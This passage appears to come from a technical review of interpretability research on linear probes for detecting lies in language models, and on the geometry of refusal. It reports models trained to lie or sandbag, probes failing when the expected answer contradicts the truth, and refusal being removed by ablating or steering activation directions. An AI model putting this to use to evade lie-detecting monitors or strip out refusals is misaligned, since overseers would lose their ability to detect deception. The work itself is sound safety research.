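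Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on four of the truth types detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, had made the models' representations of sycophantic lying less like those of other kinds of falsehood. In Qwen models, the change appeared only with a more strongly regularised probe. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the two changes could also be separate results of the same training.

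### Eight probes and fifteen personas

In role-play, what a model is supposed to say can differ from what is true. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 answers from three models in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026). Each question had been answered correctly by the ordinary assistant and falsely by one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted the persona's answer as a lie because it contradicted the assistant's default answer.

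In the easier test, each answer follows the system prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed by recognising the persona prompt. In the harder one, both answers follow the persona prompt. A third test separates truth from compliance by asking the model to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The probe then compares a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, including those for a version of the first probe that the researchers adapted to chat. An AUROC of 1 means that the probe always ranks correct answers as more truthful.

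| Training data | What the labels record | Own prompts | Persona prompt for both | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements, no chat format | Truth | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Simple statements, chat format | Truth | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | Instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Facts after an honest or untruthful instruction | Instruction | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
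| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | Deception by a character | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Instructed answers, then "Did you lie?" | Instructed lying | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | Agreement with the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" or "no" to being a helpful AI | Self-description | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" or "no" to being deceptive | Self-description | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
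| New probe | Truth, including under instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A probe can score low in the harder persona test without making a mistake. When a conspiracy theorist admits that the Moon landing was real, he contradicts what he professes to believe, so a probe for lying in character should flag the true answer. The score of 0.328 for the "Did you lie?" probe may partly reflect this. The compliance test avoids this ambiguity because the shape of the brackets has nothing to do with what anyone believes. Only one earlier probe scored above chance on it, and that probe had ranked most answers backwards in the easier persona test.

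The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues is also linear. They added training questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer, so that compliance no longer coincided with truth. Its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, since they designed the training data for this purpose. The persona results are better evidence because no personas appeared in training. Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

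### When truth and the expected answer coincide

A truth probe can make no errors in training and then be wrong whenever the model is supposed to answer falsely. Let t be +1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let the context c be +1 when the model should answer truthfully and −1 when it should answer falsely. The expected answer is then tc. If every training example has c = +1, then tc = t, so a probe that has learned tc instead of t makes no errors. When c = −1, the probe's score is −t, which is wrong every time.

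An actual probe may pick up some of each:

wᵀx = αt + βtc = (α + βc)t

Any probe with α + β > 0 classifies the training data perfectly. Where c = −1, it is still perfect if α > β but always wrong if β > α, and the training data do not determine which is larger. Negation was a case of the same problem, with polarity as the context.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) produced this failure in a language model. The system prompt contains a secret bit, which the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. Each trial uses a new pair of letters for the two answers, so the probe can't succeed by learning a letter. After reinforcement learning, Gemma-2-9B lied on every rival trial. A truth probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

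Truth was still linearly readable, though someone with only the first probe might conclude that the model had learned to hide it or had stopped representing it. The second probe could not have worked by adding together separate linear readings of the expected answer and the context, because truth is their product, as harm was in the infection and vaccination example. The activations must therefore contain truth in some other linearly readable form.

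That form might be a copy of the bit in the prompt, so Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma-2-9B, probes trained on both contexts stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which counts against simple copying. But this version relied only on instructions to make the model deceive rivals, and in a repeat run the model lied on just 54.5% of rival trials. Three attempts to teach the inferred version through reinforcement learning failed.

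Testing a probe on additional honest examples doesn't solve the problem. Jayabahu tested two probes on Llama-3.1-8B under the same system prompt, one trained with that prompt and the other with a different one. Both were perfect on ally trials, but on the same rival trials they scored 0.080 and 0.986. In the formula, the two probes could have the same α + β, with α larger in one and β larger in the other.

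The remedy is to train the probe on examples where the truth and the expected answer differ, as von Klinski and colleagues did with instructions to answer wrongly. People building a monitor for a model that nobody has yet caught lying may have no such examples. Jayabahu's better probe also had about twice as much training data, although more ally trials alone could not have determined whether α or β was larger.

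The information about truth that probes could detect also had little influence on behaviour. Adding the better probe's direction to the trained Gemma's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths and layers tested. The model could still have used information about truth encoded in another direction.

### Persona coordinates and selected subspaces

Some researchers have tried to improve transfer without labelled examples of every kind of lie. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had small Llama models play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged each character's activations, found the three main directions in which the averages differed, and trained probes using only coordinates along those directions. For most pairs of datasets, these probes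 transferred better than ones trained on full activations.

Al Zami and colleagues tested a persona direction in larger models, including Llama-3.3-70B. The hardest dataset in Liars' Bench consists mainly of models denying knowledge of dangerous topics that they have shown they have. On this dataset, at the layer the benchmark uses, the original persona direction had an AUROC of 0.148, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The characters used to derive this direction had lied by controlling what they disclosed, and none had pretended to be ignorant.

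After Al Zami and colleagues added characters who feign ignorance and honest counterparts, the direction ranked these lies better, but largely because it tracked the wording. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without using activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. When they compared only lies and honest denials with identical wording, the persona directions did no better than random directions in Llama and Qwen.

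They then built a direction for knowledge. They asked 60 easy questions and 60 that nobody could answer, wrote the same denials into the model's replies to both, and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. Because the replies were identical, the difference had to come from the questions or from the model's knowledge of the answers. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth. The two sets of questions differed in topic and form, so the direction may have captured more than knowledge.

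In three of four models, the enlarged persona direction transferred better across the whole benchmark than probes trained on a single dataset. In Llama, a probe trained on all the other datasets matched the persona direction once Al Zami and colleagues excluded the false denials of knowledge. They tested detectors at thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers in each dataset, and none caught as many as half of the lies in any model.

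A related approach is to discard the parts of an activation that are likely to mislead a probe. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-played deception and split the training activations into 100 principal components. They then looked for the few components that helped the probe on other datasets:

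| Components the probe could use | Dishonest insider-trading reports (AUROC) | Deliberate underperformance (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 that a language model judged likely to transfer | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15, selected with labelled examples of the new lies | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The bottom row shows that role-play data can train a good probe for other lies if someone knows which components to keep. However, finding all of those components requires labelled examples of the new lies, and the language model's judgement recovered only a quarter of the possible improvement for deliberate underperformance.

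Probes can do much better when researchers know which lies to expect. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested models that researchers had fine-tuned to lie in pursuit of a hidden goal. Probes trained separately for each model had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe in an earlier test of similar models. Part of the gain came from a more elaborate probe design, since linear probes on single deeper layers had medians of 0.74 to 0.86.

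### Truth probes during a conversation

The context can also change within one conversation, after the researchers have chosen their probe. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They appended both "Yes" and "No" to each question and used a probe to score how factual each answer looked from the activation on that word. The result for a set of questions is the margin

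Σ [φ(question, correct answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)]

where φ is the probe's score. A negative margin means that the probe rates wrong answers as more factual overall.

A probe trained on questions with no earlier conversation failed when the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, as the margin became negative. This is the same problem as with ally and rival, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data for their main experiments.

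Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. At different points, they asked general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and questions about the subject of the conversation. The margin stayed positive for the general questions but became negative in both conversations for questions about the subject.

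Replaying words Gemma hadn't written might have caused the change, so the researchers also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as similar as possible. The margin reversed in much the same way. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, which may use earlier messages less.

Gemma's own answers changed along with the probe's readings:

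| Questions | Correct with no earlier conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% after either conversation |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The chakra results are easier to interpret than the consciousness results, because people disagree about what a model should say about its own consciousness. In both cases, the probe may have followed the answer Gemma was likely to give. The stable margin on general questions doesn't rule this out, since Gemma still answered those correctly. Opposite-day examples taught the probe to ignore one kind of reversal, but a long conversation may reverse answers in another way. Researchers could train a new probe on labelled questions from several such conversations and test it on new ones. If the new probe worked, truth would still be linearly readable and the original direction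 would have been the problem.

The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to chakra questions when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to answer "No" after the chakra conversation. In the consciousness conversation the effect stayed roughly the same, so a successful test in one long conversation doesn't guarantee the same result in another.

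A model's persona can also change without a strange script. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites evidence that Llama-2-70B drifts significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself.

### A new belief or a new role

Under the definition of belief in Liars' Bench, Gemma did not come to believe what it said about chakras. A conversation can't change a model's belief in this sense, because its weights stay the same and a fresh conversation would bring back the original answer. The definition leaves open the harder question of whether the original belief is still present during the conversation, while the model says something else.

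Lampinen and colleagues favour the view that the model is playing a role. When they replayed an argument between two models about their own consciousness, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model appeared to have made the claims itself. After one more exchange, in which the model criticised its earlier statements, the chakra margin moved partway back. Changes this fast are easier to explain as changes of role than as changes in what the model takes to be true.

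Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much smaller changes in truth readings when models played historical figures. They used false statements that a figure such as Darwin would have accepted, and scaled the probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. System prompts and examples in the conversation changed what the models said, but there was little sign that the probe now scored these statements as true. They also compared three kinds of fine-tuning in Llama 3.3 70B. One produces emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in many other situations.

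| Fine-tuning | Rise in truth score | False claims defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training with a written description of the figure's worldview | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different claims from the first two, and the truth score in that row covers only falsehoods about historical atrocities. The table still shows that a model can sound like a character without relying on the character's beliefs, and that some training makes the model rely on those beliefs too. If a model defends a claim and reasons from it, that is better evidence of belief than a probe reading alone.

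The two studies are hard to reconcile completely. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly put the statements in the user's message, where the model isn't making the claim, while the Gemma probe read the model's own answer. But when Sturgeon and colleagues also tried putting statements in the model's reply, their results hardly changed. The difference may therefore come from the longer conversations, in which the model had apparently committed itself to a position, or from the models and probes. Role-play also had some effect on Sturgeon and colleagues' truth readings. With system prompts, false claims that a figure would have accepted scored higher relative to comparable false claims that the figure would have rejected, for all 15 personas.

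A monitor that relied on the original factuality probe would miss Gemma's false answers about chakras on either interpretation, but the possible fix depends on which one is right. If the original belief is still linearly readable during the conversation, better training data could produce a working probe. If the conversation has overwritten that belief at every layer, no probe on those activations can recover it, and the monitor would have to run the same question in a fresh conversation and compare the answers.

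## Tests for curved and interacting structure

A conversation or a persona can reverse a truth probe's reading, possibly because the model doesn't represent truth linearly. Researchers have made similar claims about refusal and other behaviours, but they use "nonlinear" for at least four kinds of structure. In the table, a and b are fixed perpendicular directions.

| Structure | Example of an activation | Problem for a single direction |
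|---|---|---|
| Flat subspace of several dimensions | z₁a + z₂b, where z₁ and z₂ vary freely | It misses part of the concept |
| Curved set of points | cos(θ)a + sin(θ)b, where only θ varies | No fixed vector increases θ on every input |
| Direction that depends on context | tca, where t is the concept and c = ±1 is the context | Its meaning reverses when c changes |
| Linear code with nonlinear processing | za, where a later layer responds only if z passes a threshold | Probes work, but steering has uneven effects |

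A flat subspace is still linear, and so are the concept cones for refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that ablating one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%. The ablation removed more correct refusals than mistaken ones, and the directions for mistaken refusals needed more components to summarise. These results don't establish the paper's conclusion that over-refusal isn't linear. Needing more components indicates a larger flat subspace, and the ablated direction came from harmful prompts, so it may have been the wrong one for harmless requests.

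The other structures are harder to tell apart. A probe trained on both contexts worked, although the inverted truth readings had suggested that the direction depends on context. A curved steering response shows a nonlinearity somewhere between the steered layer and the output, but it could be in how the model represents the concept or in how it processes that representation.

### Circles for weekdays and months

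In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case of a concept that needs more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into simpler parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never occur together, like breeds of dog.

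Engels and colleagues use two measures to test whether a two-dimensional feature can be split into simpler ones. First, they rotate the axes through many angles and estimate the mutual information between the two coordinates, which is zero if they are independent. Second, they find the narrow band that contains the largest share of the points. A high share means that much of the feature needs only one dimension. For weekdays in GPT-2, the mutual information never fell below 0.95 bits, and the best band held 47.5% of the points. By both measures, the feature looked harder to split than a typical one.

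To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped the learned directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity. In GPT-2 they found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups for irreducibility. These tests measure only how the points are distributed. Seven separate weekday directions that overlap in one plane would produce the same distribution. Similarly, in the toy network of Prieto and colleagues, correlations arranged separate month features in a circle.

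To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points throughout the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

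GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would get by guessing. A circle in the activations is therefore not evidence that a model calculates with it.

A fixed steering vector can also move some points forward around a circle and others back. Suppose the days of the week lie on a unit circle, with Monday at angle 0 and each later day 360/7 degrees further round. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is about (−0.38, 0.78). Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43), so adding the vector gives (−1.28, 0.35), and the nearest day by angle is now Thursday. Moving every day forward requires a rotation, which is still linear because it multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix.

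The calculation itself does require nonlinearity. If α is the angle of the starting day and β the angle for the duration, then

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The right-hand side multiplies quantities from the two inputs. Adding one contribution from the day to another from the duration cannot answer all 49 questions correctly, so a model that solves the task must combine them nonlinearly in some layer. The model can still represent the weekdays themselves linearly, as Engels and colleagues accept. They use "non-linear" to mean only that the subspace has more than one dimension.

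*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that a curve in a model's activations directly affected its output. The activations represented normal distributions over numbers, and the researchers steered them halfway from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. Steering in a straight line gave predictions with a mean of 500 but too much spread, while steering along the curve kept the spread close to its target of 100.

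This result is stronger evidence than a curved plot. The logarithm of a normal distribution is a quadratic, and

½[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] = (x − 500)² + 40,000

If the logits depended linearly on the activation, and the predictions at both ends were exactly normal, the halfway point would give a normal distribution with mean 500 and the original spread. The extra spread means the path from activation to logits is nonlinear, although the nonlinearity could come from later layers.

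### Few counterexamples concern safety

In their September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues list six papers with counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. Besides the circles, the counterexamples include concentric layers for token position in a small recurrent network, spirals for numbers in two-digit addition, and a spiral for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. Another paper found that some concepts depend on closeness to a central point. None of the six papers is about refusal, honesty or harm, but the survey's linear examples include refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and deception.

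Several of these shapes lie in flat subspaces, as the weekday circle does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known example of a variable that a pretrained large language model both stores nonlinearly and uses. The concentric layers are a nonlinear code, but they come from a small network trained to repeat sequences.

The shortage of nonlinear examples in safety is weak evidence that safety concepts are linear. Researchers knew to look for a circle in how models represent weekdays because the week repeats, but nobody knows in advance what shape refusal should have. The survey also covers only work that refers explicitly to the linear representation hypothesis.

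In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to measure curvature for traits closer to safety. They studied power-seeking, wealth-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction). They trained autoencoders to compress activations into short codes. For pairs of activations, they then divided the length of the shortest path between them by the straight-line distance between their codes. They reasoned that a flat space should give a ratio near 1, but often found much higher values.

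But the ratio divides a path length in activation units by a straight-line distance in code units, so a high ratio doesn't refute linearity. A decoder that only multiplied every code by 3 would give a ratio of 3 everywhere, with no curvature.

Raval and colleagues also compared steering along curves with ordinary steering by a fixed vector. In Llama-3.2-1B, the curved method raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the fixed vector. For corrigibility, the fixed vector did slightly better in Llama (21 points against 17), but in Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the curved method gained 93.4 points and the fixed vector only 2.1. In open-ended writing, scored on a 100-point scale, the curved method raised rudeness by 26.1 points in Llama, compared with 85.7 for the fixed vector, but it did better in Phi (100 against 61).

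These gains are a practical reason to try curved steering. Their cause is less certain, because the curved method also varies the steering strength from one activation to the next. A fairer comparison would also adjust the straight vector's strength for each input.

### A nonlinear picture of refusal

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) claimed that refusal is nonlinear. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through six models from the Llama, Qwen and Bloom families, the largest with about 3 billion parameters, and recorded activations at the last token of each prompt. To plot the activations, they reduced them to a few dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which is linear, and t-SNE and UMAP, which are nonlinear and designed to keep neighbouring points together.

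They scored each plot by its generalised discrimination value. After each coordinate has been standardised and halved,

GDV = (mean distance within classes − mean distance between classes) / √D

where D is the number of dimensions. Zero means that the classes overlap completely, and −1 means very strong separation. The table gives the best score for each method, with the layer in brackets.

| Model | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
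|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.45 (12 of 16) | −0.62 (9) | −0.69 (16) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 (24 of 28) | −0.60 (11) | −0.80 (15) |
| Qwen2-0.5B | −0.46 (1 of 24) | −0.73 (5) | −0.87 (5) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | −0.44 (4 of 28) | −0.71 (2) | −0.89 (18) |
| Bloom-560M | −0.41 (5 of 24) | −0.60 (23) | −0.65 (22) |
| Bloom-3B | −0.40 (6 of 30) | −0.63 (28) | −0.66 (25) |

Hildebrandt and colleagues concluded from the PCA plots that Qwen models separate the prompts in early layers, Bloom models do so best around the fifth or sixth layer, and Llama models do so gradually towards the later layers. The nonlinear plots separated the classes more clearly in every model, and some showed smaller clusters within a class. The researchers took this as evidence that refusal is nonlinear and has several dimensions.

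A better GDV in a nonlinear plot doesn't show that separating the classes requires a nonlinear method, because the score can improve even when one direction already separates them without error. Suppose the activations lie on a single line, with harmless prompts at 0 and 2 and harmful ones at 4 and 6. A threshold at 3 separates them perfectly, yet the GDV is only −0.45, about the same as in the PCA plots. If a plotting method maps each class to its own point, the GDV becomes −1.

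These methods are known to cause this kind of squeezing. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that t-SNE does so, and cites evidence from cell biology that t-SNE and UMAP plots often misrepresent which points are neighbours and which form clusters. PCA can also understate linear separation, since the directions of greatest variation may reflect topic or length instead of harm. Training a linear probe and testing it on new prompts would have been a more direct test of linearity.

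The apparent location of refusal depends on the method too. For Bloom-3B, the best layer is 6 with PCA but 28 with t-SNE. The classes are based on whether a prompt was harmful, not whether the model refused it, and the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets. The strong separation in the first layer of Qwen2-0.5B may therefore reflect wording more than refusal.

Hildebrandt and colleagues didn't change any activations, so their study can't show what shape the models use. Activations may form a curve that doesn't affect the output. For example, Engels and colleagues cite a study that found a U-shaped arrangement of the numbers from 0 to 100 in GPT-2, but no causal effect of that shape. To show that a model computes with a curve, researchers would have to move activations along it and off it, and check that the output changes as the curve predicts.

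### Many coordinates, one direction

In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) also argued against the one-direction account, based on the entries of a steering vector. They steered an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer politically sensitive questions about China. The ten largest entries of their vector at layer 42 held only 1.9% of its total magnitude, and the remaining entries decreased gradually in size. They concluded that refusal is spread over many dimensions "rather than concentrated in a single direction".

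It is a mistake to infer the number of directions from the number of nonzero coordinates. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 has four equal entries but is one direction. If we rotate the axes to line up with it, it becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), and the model's behaviour does not change. A steering vector with a single large entry would mean that refusal lines up with one coordinate of the residual stream, a much stronger claim than Arditi and colleagues made.

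The ten largest entries of a random direction in this model's 2,048-dimensional activation space would also hold about 1.9% of the total magnitude on average, if magnitude means absolute value. The spread of the entries therefore gives no information about how many directions refusal has.

The steering results are more informative. Steering with one vector at each of 16 layers reduced refusals of the political questions from 92% to 24%, while the model still refused 99% of harmful requests. In two 4-billion-parameter models, the same method lowered refusals of harmful requests to 78% and 55%. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that the larger model represents the two kinds of refusal more separately. If so, the larger model has at least two directions that affect refusal, but both could be linear.

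### Linear and nonlinear lie detectors

If honesty had a curved or interacting representation, a nonlinear probe should detect lies that a linear one misses. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared the two in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-2-27B. Their nonlinear probe adds products of activation entries to a linear score:

f(h) = wᵀh + hᵀWh + b

Such a probe can represent the infection and vaccination example, where harm was the product of two coordinates, but the matrix W makes overfitting easier. With 4,096 entries per activation, an unrestricted W would have more than 8 million distinct coefficients, so the researchers used a restricted version.

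The probes' training data combined standard examples of honesty and lying with 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration. The test data contained four other kinds of lie from Liars' Bench, including false claims about being human and false denials of dangerous knowledge. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Probe | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic regression) | 0.47 | 0.49 |
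| Linear, in a plane for truth and negation | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Quadratic | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Linear, after asking the model if it had lied | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| The same, but trained on half of each test set | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Outside the training data, the quadratic probe did worse than the linear one in Mistral and slightly better in Gemma. Nearly all of the gain in Gemma came from false denials of dangerous knowledge, where the linear probe's average AUROC was 0.33, worse than guessing, and the quadratic probe's was 0.51, about the same as guessing. Moustafa and colleagues didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

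The last two rows use the same kind of activation and the same linear method, and differ only in training data. Changing the data raised the average by 0.52 in Mistral and 0.27 in Gemma, far more than adding products did. The last row overstates what a general detector could achieve, because a probe trained on part of a test set can learn patterns specific to that set. It still shows that the lies were linearly readable within each set. The main obstacle was finding a rule that works across different kinds of lie.

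*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that this obstacle can be impossible to overcome. Its theorem concerns a model whose trigger for harmful behaviour resembles a pseudorandom function, meaning that no efficient procedure can distinguish the function's outputs from random ones. A nonlinear probe could memorise the training examples, but under standard cryptographic assumptions it could not do better than guessing on new ones. This is a worst case, and according to the paper, nonlinear probes may succeed when the trigger is simpler.

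### The non-linear representation dilemma

Nonlinear methods can also succeed too easily. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied a common test of whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers look for an invertible map φ that turns an activation into a code, with one part of the code standing for a variable in the algorithm. They run the network on two inputs, copy that part from one code to the other, and convert the result back:

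h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with one part replaced)

Researchers count the swap as a success if the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most restrict φ to rotations, and so assume that the network stores the variable in a linear subspace.

Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, a perfect map exists for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof needs only fairly weak assumptions, mainly that every input produces a different activation and that every layer can lead to every possible output. A sufficiently complicated φ can identify the input from the activation, look up the answer that the algorithm requires, and choose an activation that produces it, so φ itself performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

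The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments also covered networks that could not. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The two smallest models never learned the task. Nonlinear maps still matched the algorithm to models of every size, and reached 100% accuracy on new examples even when the models had random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, a rotation came close to a perfect match only after full training.

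A linear map may miss a variable that the network stores in a curved form, but an unrestricted map can find a variable that the network doesn't use. The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that researchers could learn one from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Tests on new kinds of input may therefore expose some false matches.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that restricting φ to linear maps helps but is not a complete safeguard. Suppose an activation is (g, n), where g is −1 for a male subject and +1 for a female one. The network chooses a singular verb if n is negative and a plural verb if n is positive, and never uses g to choose the verb. An invertible linear φ can encode each activation as (g, n − 2g). A sentence about one man, (−1, −1), then has the code (−1, 1). Replacing the first entry with that of a sentence about a woman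 gives (1, 1), which converts back to (1, 3). The verb becomes plural, as if the network used gender to choose between "is" and "are".

They found such a map in a Pythia model and another in Llama-3.1-8B that appeared to control whether the model carries a one in two-digit addition. Ablating the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The intervention could control the answer, but the model apparently didn't need those dimensions to add. The same could happen with safety behaviours if a learned direction combined a readable but unused sign of harm with a component that triggers refusal.

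Researchers could test a nonlinear account of refusal by fixing the complexity of its map in advance, fitting the map to both a chat model and an untrained copy, and trying it on new kinds of request. They would also need to ablate the structure the map identifies. If the map worked equally well in the untrained copy, or if the chat model refused as usual after the ablation, the map would be poor evidence about how the model refuses.

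## Training studies: where the geometry of safety comes from

Most studies of refusal examine finished models, so they can't show whether a single refusal direction is a general feature of neural networks or a product of how developers currently teach refusal. Researchers can test this by changing the training and measuring the directions again.

### Refusals that begin the same way

Training data for refusal are repetitive, because replies to very different harmful requests often begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that this repetition helps to concentrate refusal along one direction. Let h be the final-layer activation just before the reply, and let r be the first token of the refusal that the model should learn. The training loss for that token is −log p(r), and its gradient with respect to h is

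g = −wᵣ + Σₖ pₖwₖ

Here wₖ is the vector that the model uses to score token k, and pₖ is the probability it gives that token. Training tends to move h against the gradient, towards wᵣ and away from the vectors of tokens to which the model gave high probability. If every refusal begins with the same token, training on any harmful request pushes h towards the same vector, whatever the request's subject.

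Labunets measures concentration by stable rank. Take a matrix M with one row per harmful prompt, each row being that prompt's activation minus the average for harmless prompts. Then

sr(M) = ‖M‖²_F / ‖M‖²₂

The numerator is the total squared length of the rows, and the denominator is the most of that total that lies along any single direction. Suppose there are four harmful prompts. If all four rows are (2, 0), the total of 16 lies along one direction, and the stable rank is 1. If one row is (0, 2) instead, the best direction accounts for 12 of the 16, and the stable rank is 16/12, or about 1.33. With two rows of each kind, it is 16/8 = 2.

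A higher stable rank can make ablation less effective. If all the rows are (2, 0), ablating their average leaves nothing. If half are (2, 0) and half are (0, 2), the average is (1, 1), and ablating it from (2, 0) leaves (1, −1). Suppose the first entry makes the model begin with "I" and the second makes it begin with "No". Half of the push towards "I" then survives. But if the model decides whether to refuse from the sum of the two entries, ablation still lowers that sum from 2 to 0. More varied activations therefore protect refusal from ablation only if later layers don't combine them into the same single score.

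Labunets tested the idea in a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model. One experiment measured how activations changed after a small training step on each of 60 prompts. On average, steps towards a refusal moved the activations along the existing refusal direction, while steps towards harmful answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. The match was partial, with an average cosine of 0.56, ignoring sign, between the main axis of change and the refusal direction in a middle layer. The steps also started from a model that already refused, so they are weaker evidence about how the direction first formed.

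In a more direct, controlled experiment, Labunets fine-tuned separate copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each copy's training refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, all equally common. He compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained on more varied openings had activations with higher stable rank, and ablating the difference in means removed fewer of their refusals.

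This is good evidence that the wording of refusals can affect how well ablation works, even when the wording doesn't change which requests the model should refuse. But the evidence comes from one small model and a few dozen prompts, and Labunets tested only attacks that remove a single vector. An attacker who found that refusal occupied two or three directions could try to remove them all.

### The effect of the training method

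The training method matters as well as the wording. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to teach the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate good replies. The second did the same but added written reasoning before each reply, explaining why the request was safe or harmful. The third, ORPO, trained the model to prefer a good reply over a bad one. The methods used similar but not identical data, because ORPO needs pairs of replies.

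Ordinary fine-tuning, ORPO and training with reasoning produced different refusal directions in every model. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was largest in the middle-to-late layers after ordinary fine-tuning or ORPO, but rose only gradually across the network after training with reasoning.

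Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates a different kind of refusal computation. A simpler explanation, based on the first-token account, is that a model that has learned to reason before deciding may begin its reply in much the same way whether or not it will refuse, so the activations just before the reply would differ less. Measuring the directions again at the end of the reasoning would help distinguish the two explanations.

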